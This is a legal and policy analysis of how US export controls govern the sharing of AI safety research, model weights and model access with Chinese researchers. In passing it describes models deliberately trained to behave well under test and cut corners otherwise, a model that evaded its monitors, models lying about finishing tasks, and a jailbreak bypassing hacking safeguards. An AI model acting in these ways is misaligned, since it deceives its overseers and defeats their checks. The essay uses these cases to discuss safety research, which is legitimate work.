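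Bloomfield and colleagues propose two remedies. The first is guidance from both agencies that explains which licences suit these tests, promises faster decisions within fixed times, and confirms that testing in good faith does not break the limits on US persons. The second is a "safe harbour", a standing EAR licence exception and matching ITAR exemption that would let approved organisations work with foreign specialists without applying each time. To qualify, organisations might have to screen staff, keep records and accept audits. Bloomfield and colleagues also suggest limiting the safe harbour to people from low-risk countries, which would help British and Canadian scientists but probably not Chinese ones.

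The proposal has a drawback, since export controls also give companies a reason to test their models. If a public chatbot gives controlled information to a foreign user, the developer may be liable for an unauthorised export, so it has a reason to find out beforehand what the model will reveal. An exemption limited to testing would preserve that incentive.

Neither agency appears to have adopted the proposals. As of 17 August 2026, Part 734 had no exclusion for safety testing. The summary of BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November, covers chips, remote computing and the repeal of earlier AI controls. But a presidential memorandum of June 2026 told the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with AI companies, which may include help vetting staff. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI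 Talent*, published later, still called on the government to publish a framework for foreign employees' access.

### Chinese researchers in American laboratories

The rule affects the sharing of safety knowledge between rival states even when nobody intends to send anything abroad, because citizens of one state help produce the other's findings. Just Security cites an estimate by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology that roughly 70 percent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023. It also cites a finding by MacroPolo, a research group that tracks AI talent, that 38 percent of researchers with papers at major AI conferences, including NeurIPS 2024, had earned their undergraduate degrees in China.

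These figures do not measure nationality as the law defines it. MacroPolo counts people by where they studied, so it would include an American who earned a degree in Beijing and leave out a Chinese citizen who earned one in Boston. Neither figure separates permanent residents, who are exempt from the rule, from people on visas. The companies do not publish figures for their own staff, so outsiders cannot tell how many alignment researchers are foreign persons.

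Laboratories can keep most of these researchers on the work by adopting a technology control plan, which sets written procedures for who may see controlled information. Defence contractors and universities have used such plans for decades. AI laboratories face an added difficulty because an employee can obtain controlled information by asking an unreleased model for it, even if no document contains it. Just Security therefore recommends logging employees' exchanges with internal models and vetting people more closely the more sensitive their access. Most staff would need only basic checks, while those who run biological or hacking tests would undergo a review of their foreign contacts. California law can complicate such reviews, because an employer that hires an outside investigator must disclose the investigation's scope and let the employee request a copy of the report.

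No EAR exception comparable to those for partner countries covers Chinese citizens, so a laboratory must apply for a licence for each person, supply a résumé and keep the person away from the controlled work in the meantime. Because the State Department normally refuses authorisation for Chinese nationals, and testers cannot be sure beforehand which regime a model's answer will fall under, a cautious laboratory will probably exclude them from biological-weapons tests. The rule therefore keeps Chinese scientists out of safety work in which the two countries' interests largely coincide, since neither government wants terrorists to get such weapons from a chatbot.

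The rule does much less to restrict what researchers learn about alignment in general. Suppose a Chinese citizen on a work visa helps write the report in test case 2 and later takes a job at an unlisted university in China. Under the EAR, she needs no licence to take the report there, although her agreement with her former employer may forbid it. If she then gives it to the Beijing Academy, she needs a licence, because the EAR also control a change of user within a foreign country. BIS would be unlikely to discover such a transfer if it happened in conversation.

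## Published information and the fundamental-research exclusion

The licence requirements described so far apply only to information that is subject to the EAR. Two exclusions take most academic research outside the regulations, almost regardless of its subject or recipient. One covers publicly available information, and the other covers the results of research that scientists intend to publish. A university scientist can therefore send a finding to a Chinese institute on the Entity List when a company would need a licence to send a similar one.

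### How the two exclusions differ

Under eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published*, unclassified technology or software is "published" once the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on. Posting a report on an open website is enough, as is putting it in a public library, selling it in a journal anyone may subscribe to, or presenting it at a conference generally open to interested members of the public.

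The section also covers some material that is not yet public. An author may send a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to co-authors, editors and reviewers, in the United States or abroad, and to conference organisers and researchers doing fundamental research, provided the author intends it to become public if a journal or conference accepts it.

The exclusion in section 734.8 depends on how the information arose and whether the researchers intend to publish it. BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* defines fundamental research as work in science, engineering or mathematics whose results researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which they have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national-security reasons. Technology that arises from such research is outside the EAR if the researchers intend to publish it, even before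 anyone has written a manuscript. A university group can therefore discuss half-finished results with a visiting scholar from Beijing, or send her raw data it plans to release.

The fundamental-research exclusion covers only what the research produces. If a company lends a university its confidential tools for inspecting a model's internal workings, the university's findings may be excluded, but the tools remain subject to the EAR. The university would need a licence to send them to a listed Chinese institute.

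The ITAR have a narrower exclusion called "public domain", reproduced in CustomsMobile's *§ 120.34*, for information that the public can get from bookshops, libraries, patent offices and journals with open subscriptions. A presentation at an open conference counts only if the conference is in the United States, and other unlimited distribution counts only after the responsible government agency has approved it. Fundamental research counts only at accredited American universities and colleges, so a commercial laboratory or an independent research institute cannot rely on that part of the rule. University of South Florida's *Resources for SRAs* warns staff that unpublished results may not qualify without government approval. These limits affect few alignment researchers, because the ITAR apply only to findings connected with weapons and other defence articles.

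### What defeats the exclusions

A report is not "published" if its readers must promise not to pass it on, or if the author chooses who may have it. Classified information never qualifies. Certain ready-to-use files for making guns stay subject to the EAR after publication, as does encryption software under entry 5D002 unless it meets further conditions.

The fundamental-research exclusion is easier to lose because it depends on the researchers' freedom to publish. The table shows how section 734.8 treats common restrictions.

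| Restriction | Effect on the exclusion |
|---|---|
| A sponsor can refuse permission to publish | Lost until the restriction ends |
| A sponsor reviews the draft only to remove confidential information that it supplied | Kept |
| A review delays publication briefly, only to protect patent rights | Kept |
| A government grant keeps foreign citizens off the project, or lets the agency withhold permission to publish | Lost until the researchers have satisfied the controls and are free to publish |
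| A grant includes a general reminder that export laws apply | Kept |
| Researchers voluntarily let the US government review a draft | Kept, if they release the work in line with the review |
| A company decides to keep the result private | Lost, and the result becomes subject to the EAR |

Most alignment research is EAR99, so losing the exclusion does not by itself mean that it needs a licence. The exclusion matters more to a biology laboratory, because its unpublished results may fall under an entry on the Commerce Control List.

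For AI companies, the most important restriction is their own decision to keep a result private. Section 734.8 does not require that research take place at a university, so a company's staff can do fundamental research, but they usually need its permission to publish. The section permits review only to catch confidential information that a sponsor gave the researchers, so a company that checks each paper for anything that might help a competitor goes beyond the permitted review. A company would be unwise to treat a result as excluded before clearing it for release.

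Officials may review drafts more often as laboratories cooperate with the government on testing. A company does not lose the exclusion merely by volunteering a draft for comment. It does lose the exclusion if it accepts a contract that lets an agency block publication, at least until the agency approves.

### NSDD-189 and the Cold War dispute over open science

The fundamental-research exclusion grew out of a dispute in the early 1980s over whether the Soviet Union was exploiting American openness. According to the National Academies, Frank Carlucci, the deputy secretary of defence, complained in January 1982 that scientific exchanges were mostly one-sided and that the Soviets used them to gather information for their armed forces.

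That August, the Pentagon had papers withdrawn from an optical engineering conference in San Diego, days before it opened. *Physics Today* counted nearly 150, while Ackland and Atlas, in *U.S. Effort to Protect Research May Kill It Off, Scientists Fear*, reported more than 90 out of about 500. One author was Hajime Sakai, who taught physics at the University of Massachusetts. The government had funded but not classified his work on the atmosphere, and he said that everything in his two papers came from the open literature or his group's own experiments.

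The Pentagon and the National Science Foundation sponsored a study by a National Academy of Sciences panel under Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University. The panel reported in September 1982 that a good deal of American technology had reached the Soviet Union, but that universities and open scientific communication had contributed little. That December, the White House's *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) ordered officials to review the protection of "sensitive, but unclassified" research, a category that could have subjected scientists to secrecy rules without any formal decision that their work was secret.

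President Reagan rejected that approach in September 1985 with National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189). The directive, *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (White House, 1985), states that the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control of federally funded research, the government must classify it, and agencies should decide whether to do so before awarding a grant. The White House explained that the policy responded to widespread concern that efforts to keep technology from adversaries could also stop the free exchange of basic science.

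The directive has an exception for restrictions in "applicable U.S. Statutes". Lewis Branscomb, the chief scientist of IBM, welcomed the policy in *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted* (Physics Today, 1985). But he warned that this exception should be watched, because Congress had given agencies power over unclassified information through the export laws. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, in *The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, also reported a loophole. Branscomb noted that the policy was not limited to universities and could in principle protect open research in company laboratories.

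NSDD-189 remains in force, but it protects only federally funded research. An AI company that pays for its own alignment research has to rely on the EAR, which BIS can amend.

### What the courts have decided about code

The First Amendment's protection of free speech may limit how far BIS could narrow the exclusions. The main cases concern encryption software, which the US government used to treat as a weapon.

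As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish it. Officials told him he needed one for the source code, a set of instructions in English, and a paper explaining the mathematics. After he sued, they conceded in 1995 that he could publish the paper. The Commerce Department then took over responsibility for civilian encryption and kept the licence requirement for code.

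In *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999), a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the Commerce rules were an unconstitutional "prior restraint", a requirement to get official permission before speaking. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought publication inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, a standard the panel considered almost no limit on their discretion. Applicants could not challenge a final refusal in court, and no deadline applied once officials had referred an application to the President.

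Less than five months after the ruling, the Ninth Circuit agreed to rehear the case before a larger group of judges and withdrew the opinion (*Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice*, 1999). The government relaxed its rules before the rehearing, and the court sent the case back to the trial court. In 2003 the trial judge ruled that Bernstein no longer had standing to sue (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*).

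Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website to show students how computers work. The Commerce Department decided that four of the five programs he submitted were on the control list. It let him export a printed book chapter containing encryption code, but said an electronic version would need a licence if it contained controlled software. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. It also accepted that national security can outweigh that protection, provided the government shows that the harm is real and that the rule would reduce it. The judges sent the case back without deciding whether the encryption rules passed this test, because the government had just changed the rules.

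More recent litigation has made the legal status of code less certain. Defense Distributed, which designs 3D-printable guns, challenged a New Jersey law against distributing the files. In February 2026 the Third Circuit, the appeals court for New Jersey and neighbouring states, observed that much code works like a machine, although some communicates ideas. It ruled that code can be protected speech but that the company had not shown that its files were expressive (Bloomberg Law, *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation*, 2026). The court refused a rehearing in April (Knapp, *Third Circuit won’t revisit ruling upholding New Jersey ghost gun file restrictions*, 2026). In August, Defense Distributed and Second Amendment Foundation (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers code that communicates ideas without further proof that it is expressive.

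An alignment paper in ordinary prose has a much stronger claim to protection than a program, and even the State Department gave up requiring a license for Bernstein's paper. A program for testing models is a harder case, since researchers both read it to learn the method and run it. Published model weights, which people can hardly read, have a still more doubtful claim.

None of these cases involved a private transfer to one foreign recipient. The withdrawn *Bernstein* opinion treated the loss of a foreign audience as a burden on the speaker. That reasoning would help a laboratory that wanted to write to a Chinese counterpart. But courts are likely to be more sympathetic to a scientist who wants to publish than to a company that wants to send a confidential report to an organisation the government has listed as a security risk.

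### Test case 1: a published training method

In test case 1, a scientist publishes a paper on a training method that makes AI models follow their operators' intentions more closely, and researchers in China read it. The scientist needs no licence, because the method counts as published once the paper is on an open website or in a journal, and the controls on items, including the Entity List, then no longer apply to it. The scientist may also email the paper to the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence or to a military unit.

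The scientist could still break the law by doing more than this. If the academy's engineers ask how to make the method work on their own model, any unpublished details in the answer that the scientist means to keep private are subject to the EAR, and the scientist needs a licence to send them. The limits on US persons also apply to any help the scientist gives a Chinese military-intelligence unit.

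A laboratory may post a finding for the whole world without a licence, yet need one to give the same unpublished text to a single rival. The laboratory in test case 2 needs a licence to send its report only to Zhipu, and BIS will probably refuse it, but if the laboratory posts the report on its website, Zhipu can download it the same day.

There is a reasonable argument for treating publication and private transfer differently. Publication gives American developers the finding at the same time as their Chinese competitors and lets other scientists check the work, while a private transfer could give one Chinese company an advantage over everyone else. Requiring particular readers to have a licence would also achieve very little once a document is public.

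The argument is weaker for findings that are useful to responsible developers but dangerous to publish. For example, a report on how a model evaded its monitors might help other developers improve their monitoring, but it might also help criminals defeat it. It might be safest to share the report privately with the few companies that train the most advanced models, including Chinese ones. If one of those companies is on the Entity List, sharing the report privately requires a licence, even though publishing it openly does not. The law therefore gives laboratories a reason to publish too much or, more likely, to share nothing.

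A company that cannot get a licence could publish its research instead. Section 734.7 does not require prior approval from BIS and applies regardless of the author's motive. However, the company would lose any commercial advantage the finding offered, and it would still have to respect any contracts or secrecy obligations that covered the research.

### Drafts, closed workshops and withheld results

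Much of the exchange between American and Chinese researchers takes place before publication. An American scientist might, for example, send a draft to a co-author at the Beijing Academy before they submit it. Section 734.7 expressly covers drafts sent to foreign co-authors, provided the authors intend the work to become public if a journal or conference accepts it. It makes no exception for co-authors at listed organisations. The scientist should send only material meant for the paper or for public release with it, because the section does not cover other material sent with the draft, such as a sponsor's confidential data.

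If a journal rejects the paper, the authors can submit it elsewhere without losing the exclusion. But if they give up on publication and the American's employer decides to keep the results, any further unpublished results that the American sends to Beijing are subject to the EAR.

Closed workshops are harder to fit within the exclusion, yet officials and companies often prefer to discuss AI safety in private. An invitation-only meeting does not meet the test of unlimited distribution at an event open to the interested public. Speakers can still present results from fundamental research if they intend to publish them. But if a company engineer describes an unpublished internal test and one of the participants represents a listed Chinese institute, the engineer has released the information to that institute and needed a licence to do so, even though the meeting was about safety. A confidentiality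 rule makes this worse, because it shows that the information is not public.

An organiser can reduce the risk by asking speakers to discuss only published work and results they are about to publish. This also limits what participants can learn from each other, since people usually hold closed meetings to discuss matters they are unwilling to publish.

If a company publishes a paper but keeps the code that produced its results proprietary, the exclusion covers only the paper. The code remains subject to the EAR, and sending it to the Beijing Academy requires a licence. A university group that plans to release its code in a few months is in a better position, because the code is part of research it intends to publish. The same distinction applies to explanations that go beyond the paper.

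Some alignment methods also make models more capable, and a laboratory may withhold such a result for fear that others will use it to build more dangerous systems. Under section 734.8, once a company decides to keep technology "restricted or proprietary", it becomes subject to the EAR. The laboratory could argue that the definition of fundamental research mentions only proprietary and national-security restrictions, not restrictions for safety, but the word "restricted" makes this argument weak. It will therefore probably need a licence to share the withheld result with Zhipu or another listed developer, though it would not need one if it published the result.

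If the company later lifts the restriction and decides to publish, the result can qualify for the exclusion again. A laboratory could therefore hold a result back while it assesses the danger and then release it, but it should not send copies to listed organisations in the meantime.

### Pressure on open research in 2025 and 2026

Congress and federal agencies have put more pressure on research with China by attaching conditions to public money than by changing the two exclusions. Mayer Brown's *Fundamental Research, National Security, and the Quiet Shift Facing Universities* (2026) begins its review with a January 2021 presidential memorandum on protecting government-funded research from foreign exploitation, which the Biden administration put into effect by requiring security programmes at universities that receive federal funds. The National Science Foundation has since restricted awards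 to people and institutions associated with "malign" foreign recruitment programmes, and the Department of Education opened a new portal in 2026 for reporting foreign gifts and contracts.

Members of Congress now use joint publications as evidence against researchers. In February 2026, two committee chairmen wrote to NASA and the FBI about a Stanford professor who, according to a House investigation, may have broken a law against using NASA funds to cooperate with China. They also noted that about 58 of the professor's joint papers acknowledged Energy Department support, and that 31 of these were with a Chinese research centre on the Entity List. A scientist needs no licence under the EAR to write an openly published paper with such a centre, but may still face an investigation over the funding.

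The SAFE Research Act would have gone much further. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, proposed in *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8* (2025) that federal research agencies should not fund scientists who were affiliated with a "hostile foreign entity" or whose research collaborators were. He argued that American universities were helping China's military. Applicants would also have had to disclose five years of collaborations, gifts and travel involving China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to the American Institute of Physics. The bill counted even taking part in a conference as collaboration, according to the University of Washington's *FY26 NDAA Conference Bill Is Released* (2025), and it applied penalties retroactively.

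The House included the proposal in its version of the defence authorisation act for the 2026 financial year, but negotiators left it out of the final text in December 2025. The AAU, which represents leading American research universities, had opposed it. The final act did extend a narrower restriction, which AAU's *Provisions of Interest from the Final FY26 NDAA Conference Agreement* describes as limiting funds for fundamental research if an individual receives support from an institution on the Section 1286 list, the Pentagon's list of foreign organisations of concern.

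Mayer Brown also describes the Protecting American Research and Talent Act, which members of both houses introduced in September 2025. It would deny universities federal money specifically for fundamental research with certain foreign institutions, including any Chinese university that does work in support of national defence. Another proposal, which Congress did not enact, would have required universities to track researchers on Pentagon projects involving items under the EAR after those researchers left, and to tell the Commerce Department if they later worked with designated foreign organisations.

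None of these measures would have made publishing an alignment paper an export violation. They are compatible with the letter of NSDD-189, which allows restrictions that Congress imposes by statute. But they could discourage the scientist in test case 1 from writing the paper with a colleague in Beijing, if the scientist might lose a grant over the collaboration. Because so much contact with China takes place through universities, funding conditions could reduce the exchange of safety findings more than an export rule aimed at companies would. Such conditions would hardly affect a private AI laboratory without federal grants.

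In January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley introduced the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, which would have prohibited American companies from conducting AI research in China or with Chinese companies and banned trade in AI technology between the two countries. Under the bill, a joint alignment project between an American and a Chinese laboratory could have been illegal even if the laboratories planned to publish everything. Congress had not passed the bill by the end of 2025.

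## Controls on model weights and on access to models

Publishing a finding takes it outside the EAR, but some safety work requires access to the model itself. US policy on models changed several times between January 2025 and November 2026. BIS put the weights of the most advanced models on the Commerce Control List, never enforced that control, and later removed it. In between, the Commerce Department barred foreigners from accessing two models for 18 days. A laboratory can now send most weights to most recipients in China without a licence, but BIS has shown that it can impose a licence requirement on one company overnight.

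### Safety work that needs the model itself

Interpretability researchers study how a model arrives at an answer by recording the numbers that pass between its layers, changing some of them and seeing whether the answer changes. An ordinary chatbot returns only text, so outsiders cannot do this work through it. They need either the weights or deep access, in which the developer keeps the weights on its own computers but lets outsiders read and alter the model's internal calculations.

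Models built to display a failure raise the same difficulty. Researchers call them "model organisms", after the flies and mice that biologists study. A laboratory might train a model to behave well when it seems to be under test and to cut corners the rest of the time. Other researchers, who do not know what triggers the bad behaviour, then try their detection methods on it. A written description is of little use to them because they need a model to run the methods on. They could build their own version from the laboratory's recipe, but it might not fail in the same way, and they probably could not afford to build one if the original is very large.

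However, someone who receives the weights of a powerful model with a deliberate defect can try to train the defect away while keeping the model's other abilities. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) similarly states that safeguards, such as a refusal to help with weapons, are easier to remove for anyone who holds the weights. Some defects may be harder to remove, but the recipient can try as often as they like.

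### Entry 4E091 and its exclusions

The framework, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, appeared in January 2025, days before President Biden left office. It created entry 4E091 for the parameters (essentially the weights) of AI models trained with 10^26 or more operations, or individual calculations. The count included later fine-tuning but not the collection and preparation of training data. BIS used computation as a stand-in for a model's ability because the two tend to rise together, and said it would consider better measures if they appeared.

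The entry required a licence for exports to every country. BIS would presume approval for recipients based in 18 partner countries and territories, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, and presume denial for all others. The only licence exception was for companies headquartered in the United States or one of those 18 places, which could also keep weights in most other countries if they met strict security conditions. There was no exception for safety research, so a Chinese laboratory that wanted an American model only to study its failures would almost certainly have been refused. BIS argued that one leak could be permanent, since anyone can copy weights with ordinary computers.

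The rule also covered weights made abroad with advanced chips that were themselves subject to the EAR. On paper, it therefore restricted sharing from rival states as well as to them. A Chinese developer that trained a large enough model on such chips would have needed an American licence to send the weights to, for example, a government safety institute in Singapore.

Three exclusions narrowed the entry:

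- Published weights were outside it, whatever their size.
- A closed model (one whose weights the developer has not published) was outside it if it took fewer operations than a developer would need to match the best published model, judged by an aggregate of common benchmarks.
- A published model that someone had trained further in private was outside it if the extra training did not exceed 2×10^25 operations, or 25 percent of the operations needed to match the best published model, whichever was higher.

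Suppose the best published model took 4×10^26 operations to train, and any equally capable model would take the same. The allowance for extra training is then a quarter of that, or 10^26 operations, which is more than 2×10^25.

| Model | Training operations | Controlled by 4E091? |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model | 9×10^25 | No, because it is below the threshold of 10^26 |
| Closed model | 3×10^26 | No, because it is below the 4×10^26 of the best published model |
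| Closed model | 6×10^26 | Yes |
| Best published model, trained further in private | 4×10^26 plus 8×10^25 | No, because the addition is within the allowance |
| Best published model, trained further in private | 4×10^26 plus 1.5×10^26 | Yes |

When BIS wrote the rule, it knew of no published model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The exclusion for weaker closed models therefore had no effect at first, but it would have exempted more of them as published models improved. A laboratory could also have stayed outside the entry by starting from a published model, since training a model to display one particular failure usually takes a tiny fraction of the computation used to train the original model.

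BIS chose not to control published weights, partly for the sake of safety research. It reasoned that open weights help small, independent groups study whether models are safe and trustworthy, and help governments assess the risks. It judged that these and other benefits outweighed the dangers for the time being.

The rule also allowed companies to let foreigners use a controlled model over the internet without receiving its weights. Its security conditions for data centres abroad required operators to limit how fast information could leave through any interface to the weights (*AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)*, 2025, AGORA's online copy of the regulation). If someone could extract the weights through an interface within six months, the operator had to restrict that interface to a narrow set of functions, such as answering questions or fine-tuning. Deep access would have been hard to provide under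 these conditions, because a researcher who records a model's internal calculations needs to take a great deal of data out of it.

### Non-enforcement and repeal

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. Two days earlier, the Commerce Department called the rule "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and announced that it would not enforce it and planned to repeal and replace it.

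The announcement did not change the text of the regulations. In November 2025, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, whether the announcement was a rule under the Congressional Review Act. That law requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress before they take effect, so that Congress can vote to overturn them. Commerce replied that it had only begun the repeal process and announced how it would use its enforcement discretion.

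GAO's decision *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (12 May 2026) accepted half of this argument. GAO found that the planned repeal was not yet a final action, because Commerce still had to write a regulation. But the refusal to enforce was final, applied to everyone, and relieved companies of duties, including the duty to get a licence for model weights, so Commerce should have submitted it to Congress. GAO also confirmed that the Diffusion Rule remained legally in effect.

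The decision did not order BIS to enforce anything, so a laboratory with a large closed model faced a legal requirement that officials had promised to ignore. The law firm Pillsbury noted that companies had to make their own risk-based decisions about compliance. Because a change of policy or government could end the promise, a careful company would not have relied on it to send its best weights to Beijing.

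BIS ended the uncertainty in November 2026 with *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, which took effect on the 19th. According to National Law Review's summary, the rule removes the control on foreign-made weights, the division of countries into tiers, and entry 4E091. Holland & Knight also reports that the rule removes 4E091. National Law Review's summary predates the rule's publication in the Federal Register, so anyone about to send weights abroad should still check the current Commerce Control List.

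Unpublished weights remain subject to the EAR after the repeal. They have no control entry of their own, so they are ordinarily classified as EAR99, as an unpublished alignment report would be.

### The June 2026 order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

While 4E091 was still formally in force, the government tried a quicker way to restrict access to models. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic announced that the government had directed it to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fable 5 was available to the general public, with safeguards against certain hacking-related uses such as finding software flaws. Mythos 5 was the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, and Anthropic gave it to far fewer customers. National Law Review (2026) describes the order as the first known use of US export-control powers against a particular advanced model on national-security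 grounds.

The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States as well as abroad, including Anthropic's own employees. The company's foreign researchers could no longer lawfully use the models, even for safety work. Entry 4E091, by contrast, had exempted releases to the permanent foreign staff of American companies.

Anthropic switched off both models for all customers, including Americans, and kept others such as Claude Opus 4.8 running. It did not try to sort users by nationality. An online service usually knows a customer's account and payment details but not their citizenship, and many requests come through other companies' software. National Law Review warns that a sales platform or programming tool might send a foreign employee's question to a restricted model without anyone noticing. Anthropic could have complied by admitting only customers whose citizenship it had checked,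 but that would have been hard to arrange overnight.

According to Anthropic, the government was worried about a possible jailbreak that would bypass Fable 5's safeguards against hacking. The company called the problem narrow and said it had not received detailed written support for the government's position. A US official confirmed the Commerce Department had issued an export-control directive.

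The jailbreak does not fully explain the order. An American criminal could have used it as easily as a foreign one, and Mythos 5 already lacked some of the safeguards. Officials may have used export controls because export law gives BIS power over foreigners' access to technology but no general power to take a product off the American market. They may also have wanted a lasting arrangement with the company. *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after Anthropic's announcement. In return, Anthropic promised to search for security risks and deal with them, to contribute to standards for later models, and to tell officials about malicious activity. Access began to return on 1 July. These commitments go well beyond fixing one jailbreak, though that does not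 prove that officials had them in mind from the start.

### The legal power behind the order

National Law Review's account of the order does not name the provision that Commerce used. Entry 4E091 was still in the regulations, but it fits the order poorly. The entry controlled weights, while the order stopped people from using models whose weights never left Anthropic's computers. The entry also exempted the permanent foreign staff whom the order covered.

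A more likely basis is BIS's power to tell a particular company, in what lawyers call an "is informed" notice, that it needs a licence for specified transactions. Such a notice needs no public rulemaking and can take effect at once. When Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, lifted the order, he said that Anthropic would no longer need an export licence, which suggests that BIS had placed a licence requirement on this one company.

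This reading is weak because Part 744 of the EAR ties BIS's power to send such notices to particular dangers, such as military use or weapons of mass destruction. It is hard to see how a Canadian student or one of Anthropic's own engineers presented such a danger. Commerce could also have relied on the Export Control Reform Act itself, which authorises any other action necessary to carry out the Act unless another law prohibits it. A company challenging a similar order would probably argue that such general words cannot support a ban on nearly everyone outside the country and many people inside it. The June order was in force so briefly that a court would hardly have had time to rule on it.

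The order nevertheless affects what laboratories can plan. Suppose an American and a Chinese laboratory check that no rule requires a licence, then spend a year preparing to test a model together. BIS could still send the American laboratory a notice on the morning of the test, and the laboratory would have to stop until it had a licence or persuaded BIS to withdraw the notice.

### Joint experiments and remote computing

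The two laboratories might avoid moving any weights by running the experiment in a data centre that both can reach over the internet, but the November 2026 rule restricts some such arrangements. Under the new section 744.24, a company needs a licence to supply advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or certain other countries. The data centre needs authorisation if it later exceeds that amount.

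BIS measures a chip's computing power by its total processing performance. A rating of 4,800 is enough to bring a data-centre chip under entry 3A090, so the limit of 12 million equals 2,500 chips of that rating, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's much faster H100. An interpretability study of a small model needs only a few chips, but the limit would matter if the laboratories wanted to train a large model from scratch with a new alignment method.

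The rule could affect even a small experiment if the data centre has other Chinese customers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains that BIS counts the access that covered companies receive at one data centre, or at several that work as a unit. If BIS adds up the access of all those companies, a centre close to the limit might turn the laboratories away. The rule also covers access through an intermediary, so the American laboratory could not avoid it by renting the computers in Malaysia and giving its Chinese partner a password.

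The requirement's only exclusion is for commercial recommender systems, such as software that suggests products in an online shop, so safety research is not excluded. The laboratories could avoid section 744.24 by using the American partner's computers in the United States, because the section appears to cover only chips sent to or held in other countries. They would still have to consider what information the Chinese partner received.

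### Whether a model's answer can be an export

It is unclear whether a developer exports anything when a Chinese researcher queries its American model. BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, because the provider sends the customer no commodity, software or technology. WilmerHale regards the November rule as a significant exception to that advice. It also questions whether BIS had the authority to issue all of the rule, since BIS had earlier supported a bill granting it power over remote access, which Congress had not passed.

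The old advice fits computing power better than models. Someone who rents chips supplies the program and the data and gets back the result of their own calculation, but a model provides knowledge that the user did not have. If its output explains how to produce a listed pathogen, the user has received controlled technology, just as a colleague in test case 3 would by reading such an answer.

However, the developer does not choose the model's answer, may never see it, and may not know who or where the user is. Treating every answer as the developer's export would make a company liable for millions of conversations that it cannot read in advance. BIS might reduce that burden by considering what the company knew and which precautions it took, but it has not settled the issue.

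The government's actions do not settle whether giving someone access to a model is an export. The Diffusion Rule's conditions for foreign data centres allowed customers to use models remotely, and this was to change only if BIS imposed equivalent restrictions on computers in the United States. The June order, by contrast, required Anthropic to cut off people who could do no more than use its models. That order makes sense if access to a model, or its answers, can be an export, but it could also have rested on a power that does not require an export, such as the limits on help by US persons.

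Whether a model's answers count as exports makes no practical difference to most safety research, since nearly all the output an alignment researcher would get is EAR99 at most. It matters for organisations on the Entity List. Suppose a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence sends an American model a thousand questions to test whether it lies about having finished its tasks. Most of the replies would be false claims about small jobs, and nobody needs that information to develop or use a product. But if the researcher asks how to train other models not to lie, and the model returns a detailed and original method, the reply looks like technology. If answers count as exports, the developer would have needed a licence to let the academy receive it.

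### Test case 4: a model trained to fail

In test case 4, a laboratory considers handing over the weights of a model that it has deliberately trained to fail. Since the repeal of 4E091, the laboratory may send them to an unlisted Chinese university without a licence if no other entry covers them and BIS has not notified the laboratory that it needs one.

The laboratory may need to check the entries on hacking tools if the failure involves breaking out of a sandbox or attacking other computers, but not if the model behaves deceptively in conversation. The software entry 4D004 might cover a model trained specifically to generate intrusion software, though it is uncertain whether weights are software. The Bureau of Industry and Security described AI models as software programs in the Diffusion Rule but put their weights in a technology entry.

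For other recipients, the answers are the same as for the report in test case 2. The laboratory needs a licence for the Beijing Academy, the listed Zhipu companies or a military-intelligence unit, but ordinarily doesn't need one for an army research unit that is not on the Entity List.

None of these answers depends on how powerful the model is. Under 4E091, a defective version of the laboratory's largest closed model would have needed a licence if the original did, because the count of operations included the original training. The regulations now treat that version the same as a small model that cost a few thousand dollars. However, BIS would probably still intervene if an American company sent its most advanced weights to China, even with a deliberate defect. After the June order, a laboratory should expect a notice forbidding the transfer as soon as officials hear of it, and would be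 wise to ask BIS beforehand.

The laboratory could share the finding without the weights by sending the training data and instructions, so that the recipient can produce the same failure in its own model. The data and instructions are EAR99 technology, like the report in test case 2, and they give the recipient none of the original model's other abilities. The laboratory could also keep the weights and let the recipient's researchers experiment on them remotely. Remote access suits an unlisted university, but with a listed institute the laboratory would risk a violation whenever it explained its unpublished methods, and possibly whenever the model answered a question.

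Publishing a model's weights, like publishing a paper, avoids the licence requirement for every recipient, including the academy. This is usually the simplest course for a small model, because it gives others little beyond a subject for research. Publishing a defective version of a leading model would give that model's abilities to anyone who could train the defect away. The laboratory would do better to reproduce the failure in a small model and publish that, although the failure may be cruder there and so easier to detect.

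## Arms-export rules and the reliability of military AI

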